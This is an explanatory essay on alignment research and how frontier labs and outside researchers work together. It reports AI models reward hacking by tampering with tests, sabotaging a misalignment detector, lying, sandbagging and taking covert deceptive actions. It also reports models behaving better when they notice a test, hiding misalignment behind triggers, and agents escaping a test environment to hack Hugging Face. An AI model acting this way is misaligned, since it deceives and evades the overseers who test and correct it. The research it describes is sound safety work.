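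In Tan and colleagues' simplest test, a GPT-4.1 model trained on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters learned to use both. When the researchers added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model replied in English, often still in capitals.

Their explanation is that training changes a model most when the model gave the data a low probability. If a model would give a particular insecure answer 2 percent of the time, the loss on that example is −ln 0.02, or 3.9. If a prompt asking for insecure code raises the probability to 80 percent, the loss falls to 0.22. If we treat the answer as a single choice, the push on the model is proportional to one minus the probability, so it drops from 0.98 to 0.20, about a fifth as strong. Training therefore puts much less pressure on the model's general character, because the prompt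 already accounts for the answer.

Tan and colleagues checked this with invented facts. They trained a small Qwen model to associate "Alice" with writing in capitals and "Bob" with speaking Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training. Prompts of similar form that didn't mention the unwanted behaviour had little effect.

The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sharply reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. One contained only harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned their narrow tasks, so the one trained on insecure code continued to write insecure code.

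Wichers and colleagues tested whether useful skills survived in small open models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model entirely on cheating answers to programming problems, which hard-coded the result that the visible test expected. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems properly after training than before. The prompts that most strongly produced the bad behaviour in the untrained model tended to work best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 across four tests.

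The method has limits. A developer has to know what the unwanted behaviour is before training. Wording also matters unpredictably. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but the same sentence starting with "Respond" worked far less well. In two of the six models, inoculation increased obedience to requests for the bad behaviour. Anthropic also reports in its post on the work that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a researcher who had hoped to include harder cases in an inoculation paper reports that no prompt gave a clean reduction on a dataset of realistic cheating.

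### Cheating in Claude's training

In late 2025, an Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues moved the question from artificial datasets to the kind of reinforcement learning that produces Claude. Models in such training sometimes learn to reward hack, meaning they get a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check their code. Anthropic found that a model that learned to do this became misaligned in other ways. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model produced a weak tool when asked to build one for detecting misalignment, and strictly forbidding the cheating made the misalignment worse. The effect of the prohibition fits the persona account, since a model that cheats against orders is practising disobedience as well as cheating.

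Ordinary safety training only partly fixed the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. RLHF on chat-style prompts eliminated misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained when the model worked as an agent. Inoculation worked much better. Telling the model in the training prompt that reward hacking was allowed reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. Anthropic recommended the technique for production training and said it had started using it for Claude. These are strong results from a realistic setting, but outsiders cannot check them on Claude.

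### Misalignment behind a trigger

Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies and found that each could hide emergent misalignment instead of removing it. The models passed the standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training data. The table gives four of the cases.

| Model and training | Ordinary prompts | Prompts resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
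| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, Hitler persona with inoculation | Usually 1% or less | Near 100% |

The first three rows show how often the models gave misaligned answers. The last shows how often a model trained on facts from Hitler's life gave its name as Hitler when the prompt contained the original inoculation. The rate was lower, at 31 percent, without any inoculation, so in this case inoculation had created a trigger for the persona. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", set off the persona in many cases.

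The first row also helps explain why Wang and colleagues at OpenAI saw the toxic persona feature rise long before their questions detected any misalignment. The questions may have lacked the right cue. The second row is more encouraging for OpenAI's approach, since very little misalignment remained after 10,000 harmless examples.

Anthropic's training differs from these experiments in ways that probably make it safer. In reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers, while most of the experiments used answers from another model. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own false answers to trivia questions, the inoculation prompt later triggered misalignment 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent when the answers came from Qwen. Claude also writes out its reasoning during training. In a test with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning cut the triggered rate to 3.1 percent, compared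 with 18.4 percent in an earlier run without it. Reward hacking is also milder than imitating Hitler, so there may be less to suppress. But when Anthropic tried to apply inoculation after the fact, by rewriting old transcripts and fine-tuning on them, it failed to prevent misalignment, which is consistent with Dubiński and colleagues' results.

Other groups tried in 2026 to narrow the triggers. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes replacing the prompt with a small, removable set of weights, which leaves fewer surprising triggers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests selective inoculation, which leaked less of the unwanted trait than the standard method in all 36 comparisons. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented marker instead of an ordinary phrase, but every related cue still raised misalignment, and a sentence denying that the marker applied often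 did too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) may help developers look for triggers, because prompts whose activations are closer to those of the inoculation prompt bring back more of the behaviour. Developers still have to know which training examples were bad before they can search for triggers near them.

### How fast the labs took it up

Emergent misalignment led to a change in Claude's training less than a year after it was reported in an outside preprint, and inoculation prompting was used in Claude's training within three months of its first publication. Direct preference optimization took about a year to reach a released Llama model, and sparse autoencoders took about two years to reach a pre-release audit of Claude.

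One reason for the speed is that inoculation is simple to apply. It adds a sentence to the training prompts and needs no extra data, new loss function or access to the model's internals. Another is that Anthropic's staff and outside researchers were in contact. Betley and colleagues thanked an audience at Anthropic for comments on their work, and two Anthropic researchers advised one of the inoculation papers. Outside researchers supplied the finding and the control experiment that pointed to a remedy, and Anthropic's staff helped develop that remedy while others were doing the same.

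Much less evidence exists about findings that labs passed over. David Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences that a developer could apply during fine-tuning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, two of these are not common in production: penalising drift from the original model, and steering activations towards an evil persona during training. Both require changes to the training software, and the drift penalty also requires running a second model. The defence that worked best mixed in ordinary instruction examples, selected because an aligned model would be likely to write them and a misaligned one would not. Labs already routinely mix good data with bad, though they don't necessarily select the good data this way.

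That is the judgment of outside researchers. A lab may have tried the drift penalty and dropped it, or may use it without saying so. Labs like to announce the safety methods they adopt but have little reason to list the ones they dropped, so public examples probably make outside alignment research look more influential than it is.

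## Research done jointly by labs and outsiders

Anthropic and outside researchers share the credit for inoculation prompting, and much recent alignment research is also joint work between labs and outsiders. Outsiders usually supply people, tests or an independent judgment, while a frontier lab (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta) supplies the model and decides how much of it the outsiders may see.

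### OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, published a joint study of scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI described the study in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), and Apollo Research described it in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025).

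Nobody can observe a secret aim directly, so the team counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The team never told a model to do this but put it in situations where doing so would help. In one test, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had to grade a transcript of itself underperforming on purpose, after learning that the company would not deploy it if anyone found out. Sometimes o3 graded honestly only because it had correctly guessed that it was being tested. In rare cases it believed a claim that nobody could check its reasoning, and gave a false grade.

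The team then tried deliberative alignment, which trains a model to read a set of rules and reason about them before it acts. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations and refuse tasks it cannot do within the rules. The team trained o3 and the smaller o4-mini on a narrow set of situations, then tested them on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Other researchers had built these tests separately, using different methods.

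| Share of test runs | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Model mentions that it is being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The second row makes the first harder to interpret, because the team also showed that o3 behaves better when it reasons that someone is testing it. In o3, explicit mentions of being tested rose by 2.2 points while covert actions fell by 12.6, so the mentions can't explain most of the improvement. For o4-mini the figures are 4.6 and 8.4, so awareness could explain up to about half. Awareness that a model doesn't write down could explain more.

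In OpenAI's internal test on conversations typical of real ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. The company doesn't fully understand why the gain was so much smaller than in the other test, which uses different methods.

The team also gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then applied the same training. This largely suppressed the goal, though further probing found lapses. The team did not try to make the model resist the training, so the test was easier than the case that worries researchers most. Later training on ordinary skills such as coding raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 0.3 to 0.8 percent.

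OpenAI led most of the model training and provided the infrastructure. Apollo led the evaluations and analysis, and built training environments. During the project, OpenAI let Apollo read the hidden reasoning of both models but limited how much Apollo could request.

An outside group could have run the behavioural tests on released models through an API, but it could not have read o3's hidden reasoning to tell an honest grade from one the model gave because it suspected a test. It also could not have made one of the study's most worrying measurements, which compared two checkpoints from an experimental OpenAI run that trained a model only for capabilities. Mentions of being tested rose from 2.0 percent at the earlier checkpoint to 20.6 percent at the later one. A model can evidently become much harder to test without any safety training.

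### Who gets the credit for a joint paper

If a paper is credited in full to every organisation that employs one of its authors, OpenAI and Apollo each get credit for one paper from this study. Crediting only the lead organisation would require choosing between the one that led the training and the one that led the evaluations. Fractional counting would split the credit by the number of authors from each.

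A policy paper published in September 2026, which warns that AI could soon speed up its own development, shows the differences clearly. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, names six of its authors: Alan Chan, the lead author, and Sam Manning, both of the think tank GovAI; the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The table treats these six as the full list.

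| Rule | Outsiders' credit | Labs' credit |
|---|---|---|
| Lead author | 1 paper | None |
| Any author | 1 paper | 1 paper |
| Fractional counting | Two-thirds | One-third |

Outsiders led this paper by any ordinary standard, but it would be included in a count of papers with a lab author, and its influence, measured by citations, could be credited to OpenAI or Anthropic.

Papers written jointly by companies and outside institutions are a minority in AI research generally. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) examined the affiliations on all 20,549 papers from two large conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023, and found that 1,919, or 9 percent, had authors from both companies and other institutions. The share of joint papers grew from about 2018, peaked around 2020 and 2021, and then fell. Academics led most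 of these papers. The study classifies nonprofits and government bodies as academic, so a paper by Apollo and OpenAI would count as a collaboration with academia.

### A network of 200 safety papers

A preliminary study of co-authorship in AI safety built a network from 200 papers published between 2015 and 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. It links authors who share a paper and gives each link a strength of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors on the paper. Two people on a five-author paper have a link of 0.5, and two people on a 101-author paper have a link of 0.1. Without this adjustment, a few papers with very long author lists would dominate the network.

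The strength of a link between two institutions is ln(1 + a × b), where a and b are the numbers of authors from each. A ten-author paper split evenly between two institutions gives a link of 3.3, and a nine-to-one split gives 2.3.

The study scored each author by how often that person lies on the shortest path between two other people, as a measure of how much they connect others. Authors with several affiliations made up fewer than 10 percent of the total but more than 60 percent of those scoring above the 75th percentile. Most of them had moved between universities and industry in mid-career.

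These percentages are consistent only if no more than about 300 people, a sixth of the authors, score above the 75th percentile. That is possible because someone with a single paper usually connects nobody, so a large majority of authors probably score zero. The method also produces some of the result, because an author needs at least two papers both to show a change of employer and to connect separate groups. A fairer test would compare people who had written the same number of papers.

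Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have the most papers in the set, but they rank well below the elite universities on a measure that favors institutions with well-connected collaborators. Even so, institutions were about as likely to work with a different type of institution as chance would predict. The score was 0.087, on a scale where 1 means that each type works only with its own.

Some readers objected to how the study's team chose its papers. The team had collected the 200 papers by hand, starting from landmark papers and checking them against four expert reading lists. One commenter pointed out that the MATS fellowship alone has contributed to about 185 papers, and that fellowships borrow their mentors from other institutions. Fellows may also list their university as their affiliation, so a project that a fellow did with a lab mentor and a nonprofit's funding could make a university look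 central. The team agreed that this might be happening and said they would check how often.

The choice of papers could also make the labs look more isolated than they are. A list of landmark papers will tend to include the labs' best-known in-house projects and leave out ordinary papers on which a lab employee advised students. In the conference count, by contrast, Google DeepMind's staff joined more safety papers than they led.

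### Fellowships

MATS draws its mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, the programme had trained 446 fellows in four years, and about 80 percent of its alumni work directly on AI safety or security. Around a tenth have co-founded start-ups in the field. One is Apollo Research, so OpenAI's partner in the scheming study came partly out of a programme in which lab staff teach outsiders.

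Anthropic also runs its own fellowship programme, which has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 65 percent have published work from their fellowship. One project found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. A model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, but only if both had started from the same base model. Another fellow's method for quickly blocking new kinds of jailbreak became a key part of the safeguards on some of Anthropic's released models. The programme also covers the supervision of untrusted models, a line of research that Redwood Research began.

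Anthropic's programme gives its fellows more money for compute than MATS does. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* lists $8,000 a month for ten weeks, or about $18,000 in all. Anthropic's fellows get about $15,000 a month for four months, or $60,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, $60,000 would pay for 30,000 GPU-hours, around two and a half times what the Allen Institute for AI used for the last stage of training its largest Tülu 3 model.

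Anthropic's fellows also have less say over what they study. Mentors pitch projects that match the company's research priorities, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. More than 35 percent of past fellows have since joined Anthropic full time. These projects fit better under joint work than outside work, even though the fellows are not regular employees. MATS projects can fall into either category, since a fellow's mentor may work at Redwood or at OpenAI.

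Some people worry that fellowships train staff for capabilities research. About 4.5 percent of more than 600 alumni of nine programmes, or some 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams, according to a quick estimate in one review. That is a small share, but the estimate involved a lot of guesswork, and nobody knows how many of those people would have joined a lab anyway.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

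Evaluators such as METR have more access to the labs' newest models than almost any other outsiders. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and unpublished details of how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside the companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

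Some of METR's earlier agreements had let companies approve its reports before publication. This one did not, although the companies kept other kinds of control:

- Each company decided which of its private information METR could publish.
- A company could leave at any point before that decision without anyone announcing it, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.
- METR noted a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

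METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusion, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A commenter on the report concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right for now, since no company has to take part.

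Outside researchers with access to companies' systems have still reported findings that the companies had reason to dislike. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise.

Another investigation followed in August, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Its contributors were two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor. OpenAI would therefore get no credit in a count of authors, though the investigation depended on records of what its agents did.

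### Governments, donors and people who change sides

Two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, evaluate frontier models. The British institute also helps fund METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

Donations pay for most of METR's work, and it lists foundations such as the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences among its supporters. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses. If a lab withdrew this access, METR's research would become more expensive, and research on that lab's unreleased models would become impossible.

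Staff also move from labs to outside organizations. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes leaving Anthropic to join METR. Benton thinks that many safety researchers at the labs want to do the right thing but feel trapped in a race, and that governments will not find the will to restrain that race while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier.

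Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has held roles both inside and outside frontier labs. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and then worked on testing frontier models at a US government centre. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He still advises the government centre, but the Foundation states that he will take no part there in matters concerning OpenAI or in any evaluation of models. The government has therefore lost one of its most experienced evaluators, at least for that work.

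In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He writes that his appointment is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour it can verify.

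### Is joint work outside work?

Christiano's decision started an argument on the forum LessWrong about independence. In the comments on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, one critic argued that AI companies have captured much of the safety field, and that ties to OpenAI have led safety researchers, including the critic and Christiano, to act with less integrity. The critic had resigned from Constellation, a research community where Christiano's views are influential. Another commenter thought it reasonable for some people to join powerful institutions and give up part of their public voice, as long as others stay fully independent.

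Part of the dispute was about what former employees are free to say. Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard departure agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company, and said he had not discussed it publicly before. He also said that he holds no OpenAI shares. One commenter who had raised the concern found his explanation reasonable. Agreements like this still weaken the case for treating former lab employees as independent witnesses, especially if nobody knows who has signed one.

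There is good evidence that working with a lab does not always stop researchers from criticising labs. The day after their paper with Pachocki and Clark came out, Chan and Manning criticised the labs at a press briefing. Chan said, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," and added that labs often run models internally without their safeguards. But the GovAI researchers needed no private access for their paper, so they had less to lose than METR would.

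The two accounts of the scheming study also differ in ways that suggest some independence. OpenAI called the reduction in covert actions a significant win, while Apollo wrote that the method, as tested, would not be enough for future models. OpenAI also published the weaker result from its own chat test, which Apollo's summary leaves out.

Control over publication matters more than who employs the authors. Cotra (2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can check their judgment and spot an evaluator who is too friendly. Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, admits that its report describes the methods but omits the prompts and code. Redactions can undo much of the benefit of publishing, as they did in METR's later study of Anthropic.

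The effect of joint work on the choice of questions is harder to judge. A lab that picks the projects may steer outsiders away from topics that would embarrass it, and a fellow who hopes for a job there has a reason to go along. But lab staff know which problems appear in real training, and outsiders working without them may study problems that no longer exist. Cotra expects outsiders to weigh safety against speed differently, because they would suffer from a loss of control but stand to gain much less than company employees from going faster. This is a reason for some outsiders to choose their own questions. Researchers like that discovered emergent misalignment using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without a mentor at the company.

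It seems best to credit each part of a joint project separately. Apollo's tests are outside work, which other outsiders could partly repeat on released models, and the training of o3 is lab work. Credit for the analysis of o3's hidden reasoning belongs to both, since Apollo led it and only OpenAI could permit it.

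## What different secrecy regimes would cut off

A lab can withdraw the kind of access that OpenAI gave Apollo Research, stop publishing its methods, or stop letting outsiders use its models at all. A government can restrict what outsiders publish. Each kind of secrecy stops a different flow of knowledge, so each would have changed the earlier histories differently. The frontier labs here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the leading Chinese developers.

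### Three kinds of secrecy

If labs stopped publishing their methods but kept selling their models, they could still use outside research, but outsiders and rival labs could no longer build on their results. DeepMind could not have diagnosed the mistake in OpenAI's scaling laws, because it worked from OpenAI's published formulas. Conjecture would not have had the Anthropic paper that proposed dictionary learning for language models, so outside work on sparse autoencoders would probably have started later. Such a policy would now set back alignment research more than capabilities research, because labs already keep most of their capabilities methods private.

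A lab could keep publishing but stop giving outsiders access to its models. Muon would still have been developed, since Jordan's team did not use a lab's model. Researchers would probably have discovered emergent misalignment later, because Betley and colleagues relied on OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

A law or security classification that restricted outside publications would stop outsiders' ideas from reaching the labs and keep outsiders from reading one another's work. Muon first appeared as a public web post, so an American rule of this kind could have kept it from Moonshot, while OpenAI could still have hired Jordan. Meta might never have seen direct preference optimization, which came from a Stanford paper. Lawmakers could exempt alignment research, but they would then have to decide whether a cheaper way to train a popular assistant counts as alignment. One country's law would also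 miss research done abroad, such as RoPE, which came from a Chinese company.

Contracts can have a similar effect without any law. Strauss and colleagues note that academic partnerships with AI companies typically give outsiders very limited access and require the company's approval to publish. Commenters on *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, recall that OpenAI once gave the purely pretrained version of GPT-4 to almost any outside researcher who asked. One of them thinks that getting an unreleased model may now require government approval.

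### What labs still disclose

Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's AI publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, along with some evidence of a wider decline. They give two explanations for DeepMind's fall. The company was reportedly holding papers back for competitive reasons, and it had also changed from a pure research lab into the home of Gemini, Google's main AI product. People who build products write fewer papers even if nobody forbids it. Outsiders lose the results in either case, but a change of policy could reverse only the deliberate withholding.

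Developers also now rarely disclose details about the models themselves. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made the code fully open for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on topics such as training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from revised criteria and the addition of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all of which scored in the bottom half. Without xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each, the 2025 average would be about 45.

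Scores also fell at individual companies, from 60 to 31 at Meta and from 55 to 18 at the French developer Mistral. The new criteria may explain some of this, but Meta also disclosed less. It described the training of Llama 3 in enough detail for Barnett to trace its components, then published no technical report for Llama 4. IBM, which is not a frontier lab, scored 95 and lets auditors see its training data.

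### The gap between internal and released models

Labs usually have better models than the ones they sell. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months of testing and further development before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a new class of model with advanced hacking skills, for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

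The best measurement of the gap between internal and public capabilities comes from a chart in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. The chart gives capability scores for the company's public models and internal snapshots, dating each snapshot from when most employees could use it. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses the chart to compare internal and public capabilities for every day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 points on the capability index, AECI. It was 5.4 points after allowing for a period when Anthropic withdrew its newly released Fable model, and 4.5 under another adjustment.

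On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January 2026. The scales may differ, but if a point means roughly the same on both, a 5-point gap means Anthropic's employees were about two and a half months ahead of its customers. This estimate covers only one company. The period measured also starts with the arrival of Mythos, so the gap is probably larger than it would be in a quieter period.

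Long delays are not new. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for ten months. Redwood Research nevertheless judged that employees no longer learned about new capabilities much sooner than outsiders, because competition pushed companies to release models quickly. The 2026 figures suggest that Anthropic's employees now do learn about them much sooner.

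The gap may be larger for the most capable models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who describe unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the released ones. Some employees doubt that the companies can ever release them safely. Anonymous employees may exaggerate, but an unreleased version of Claude did produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

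Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. As progress speeds up, a delay of the same number of months means a larger difference in ability. Preparing a public release also takes work that doesn't help a lab's own research, such as building filters and teaching the model to make slides. And a lab that expects to reach superintelligence soon has less reason to care about this year's sales.

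Sales are also the main reason to doubt this prediction. The LessWrong post suggested that the models of mid-2026 might be the last generation on general sale. When a commenter asked how companies could keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models, the post's author put the chance of that generation being the last at perhaps 10 percent.

### The case that secrecy hurts alignment more

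Most full-time safety researchers work outside the frontier labs, and a great deal of alignment research studies how particular models behave. Researchers can test a faster optimizer on a small model they trained themselves, but they have to use a new model to find out whether it hides its intentions. Parts of the scheming study also required checkpoints that OpenAI never released.

*Model access for third-parties* lists five ways in which outsiders can lose access, from the most to the least serious:

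1. The lab never releases its best model.
2. It releases the model late.
3. Safeguards make the public version refuse requests that staff can make freely.
4. The model costs too much, or the lab limits how much each customer can use it.
5. Outsiders cannot fine-tune the model for their own work.

Several commenters had already run into problems with safeguards, which the post predicted would matter little. One said that cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge problem for research on controlling untrusted models. Another said that Apollo Research could use Fable only with strict filters on AI research requests. OpenAI, however, gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for an evaluation before release.

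Access also matters because models now do research. If insiders have much better models than outsiders do, a small lab team could accomplish more than a much larger group outside. The post illustrates this with forecasts of how much AI will speed up software research, and rough estimates of the speedup for people whose models are three or six months older.

| Date | Newest internal model | Three months behind | Six months behind |
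|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

With a three-month delay, insiders would work 1.4 times as fast as outsiders in June 2028 and about 20 times as fast eleven months later. These numbers depend heavily on the forecast's assumption of faster-than-exponential progress. If progress were steadily exponential, a three-month delay would always leave insiders ahead by the same factor. According to the post, the table probably overstates the gap, because AI speeds up many outsiders' work less than it speeds up software work.

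*Beware delaying public deployment* adds that late releases leave society less time to understand a new technology and concentrate power in fewer hands. It raises much the same concern about safety research, that outsiders would lose better models to study and work with.

A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that most of the good safety work will happen outside the leading company when it matters most. The headcounts support this. Even if Anthropic has 120 safety researchers, the high estimate used earlier, they make up only about 15 percent of the field. A safety researcher at a lab that has fallen behind would need outside access just as an academic does. But headcounts leave out AI labour, most of which the leading company may own.

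### Four replies

Labs can still read everything outsiders write, unless a law stops outsiders from publishing it. Anthropic could take up the idea behind inoculation prompting from a public paper, and publishing less itself would not cut off such ideas. But outsiders who know little about current models will have less to offer. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that this lack of information already keeps outside scientists from contributing much to safety standards. Secrecy also hurts the labs, which find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private and so learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents. If every lab stopped publishing, each would also lose the others' alignment research.

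Open-weight models are a stronger reply, because they have supported much of the outside work described earlier, including most tests of sparse autoencoders since 2023. A four-month lag seems tolerable for that research, but the lag could be nearly eight months. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though faulty hosting by third-party providers may have lowered the open models' scores on the private tests. Researchers limited to open weights would also lag by the gap between public and internal models, perhaps another two and a half months.

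The delay matters little for a problem that appears in models of every size. It matters more for emergent misalignment, which was much weaker in the open models that Betley and colleagues tested, and most for behaviour that appears only in the newest systems. The supply of open models also depends on a few companies that could stop releasing them. Stanford HAI warns that three of the most influential, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, reveal little about their practices even though they publish weights.

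Another reply is that the labs now have large safety teams with better access than any outside researchers, so a lab that closed itself to outsiders would keep the people best placed to do the work. Some of the people Mills interviewed see keeping frontier models inside the top companies as a solution.

The commenter who expects most safety work to happen elsewhere replies that a lab could restrict its best model to a small group of employees, so that even its safety researchers lost access. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a safety team has any influence, and employees told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company may slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurts its own interests.

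The last reply is that capabilities research also relies on outsiders. They made 17 of the 36 components in Barnett's catalogue, so shutting them out might slow both kinds of research equally. This is a good argument about a law that restricts outside publications, but a much weaker one about labs that withhold their own models, because the people who created FlashAttention and Muon didn't need a lab's model. If labs withheld their models, outside capabilities ideas would still reach the labs, while outside alignment researchers would lose access to the models they study.

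Outside capabilities researchers would still lose something, since they use AI agents too. Conversely, every public release gives better agents to people trying to build more powerful models. Some people in the safety field want to keep even alignment ideas within a trusted circle because they think almost any insight into AI could speed up its development. RLHF is a real example of this, but a closed circle would also have kept it from the people who improved on it with direct preference optimization.

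### Proposals for more openness

Patel proposes closing the gap by law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a lab may use a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel would require the lab to sell the model to the public for at least 90 days during that wait. Brinton similarly wants labs to use only released models for their own AI research.

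In response to the objection that some models are too dangerous to release, Patel argues that such a model is also too dangerous to build its successor, because it could corrupt training data or leave weaknesses for later models to exploit. This is persuasive for a model that might act against its developers, but less so for misuse, since a lab can trust its employees, but not every customer, not to ask for a bioweapon. Patel would also let released models refuse advanced machine-learning research, so that foreign rivals can't use them to catch up. This is close to the restriction that safety researchers on LessWrong were complaining about, so outside evaluators would need an exemption.

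The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, went much further in July 2026 with *AI 2040*. The group calls this scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to regulate frontier AI together, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo gave buying time as the plan's first principle and total research transparency as its second. The aim is to stop AI projects from hoarding secrets for competitive reasons. Under the transparency that Cotra (2026) describes in *Total research transparency would be nice*, anyone could see roughly everything an AI researcher can, including training code, network designs and scaling curves, and could run any experiment a researcher can, including fine-tuning. If one side disliked what it saw, the two would discuss it and perhaps ban it.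 Model weights would stay locked away, even from the researchers, and customer data would remain private.

Such a regime would remove all three kinds of secrecy at once. The plan in *AI 2040* relies on many people having access to roughly human-level AI for many years, one author says in a discussion of it, in the hope that they will make progress on the harder philosophical problems. The drawback is that better algorithms would spread to everyone. Plan A allows this and has governments steer progress towards larger training runs instead. That would be a big change if Kaplan is right that most recent gains have come from algorithmic progress.

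Cotra's support for the idea comes from experience with METR's Frontier Risk Report. To prepare it, the evaluators had to justify in advance how each question related to misalignment, so they could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared, and when a wider group could join the discussion, they raised many new considerations.

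With full transparency, outsiders would not need to know beforehand which facts will matter. Compliance would be almost trivial to check, and rival companies' researchers, who have the most relevant expertise, could point out violations as they happened. Cotra adds that companies would find it much harder to build secret loyalties into systems that governments and armies depend on.

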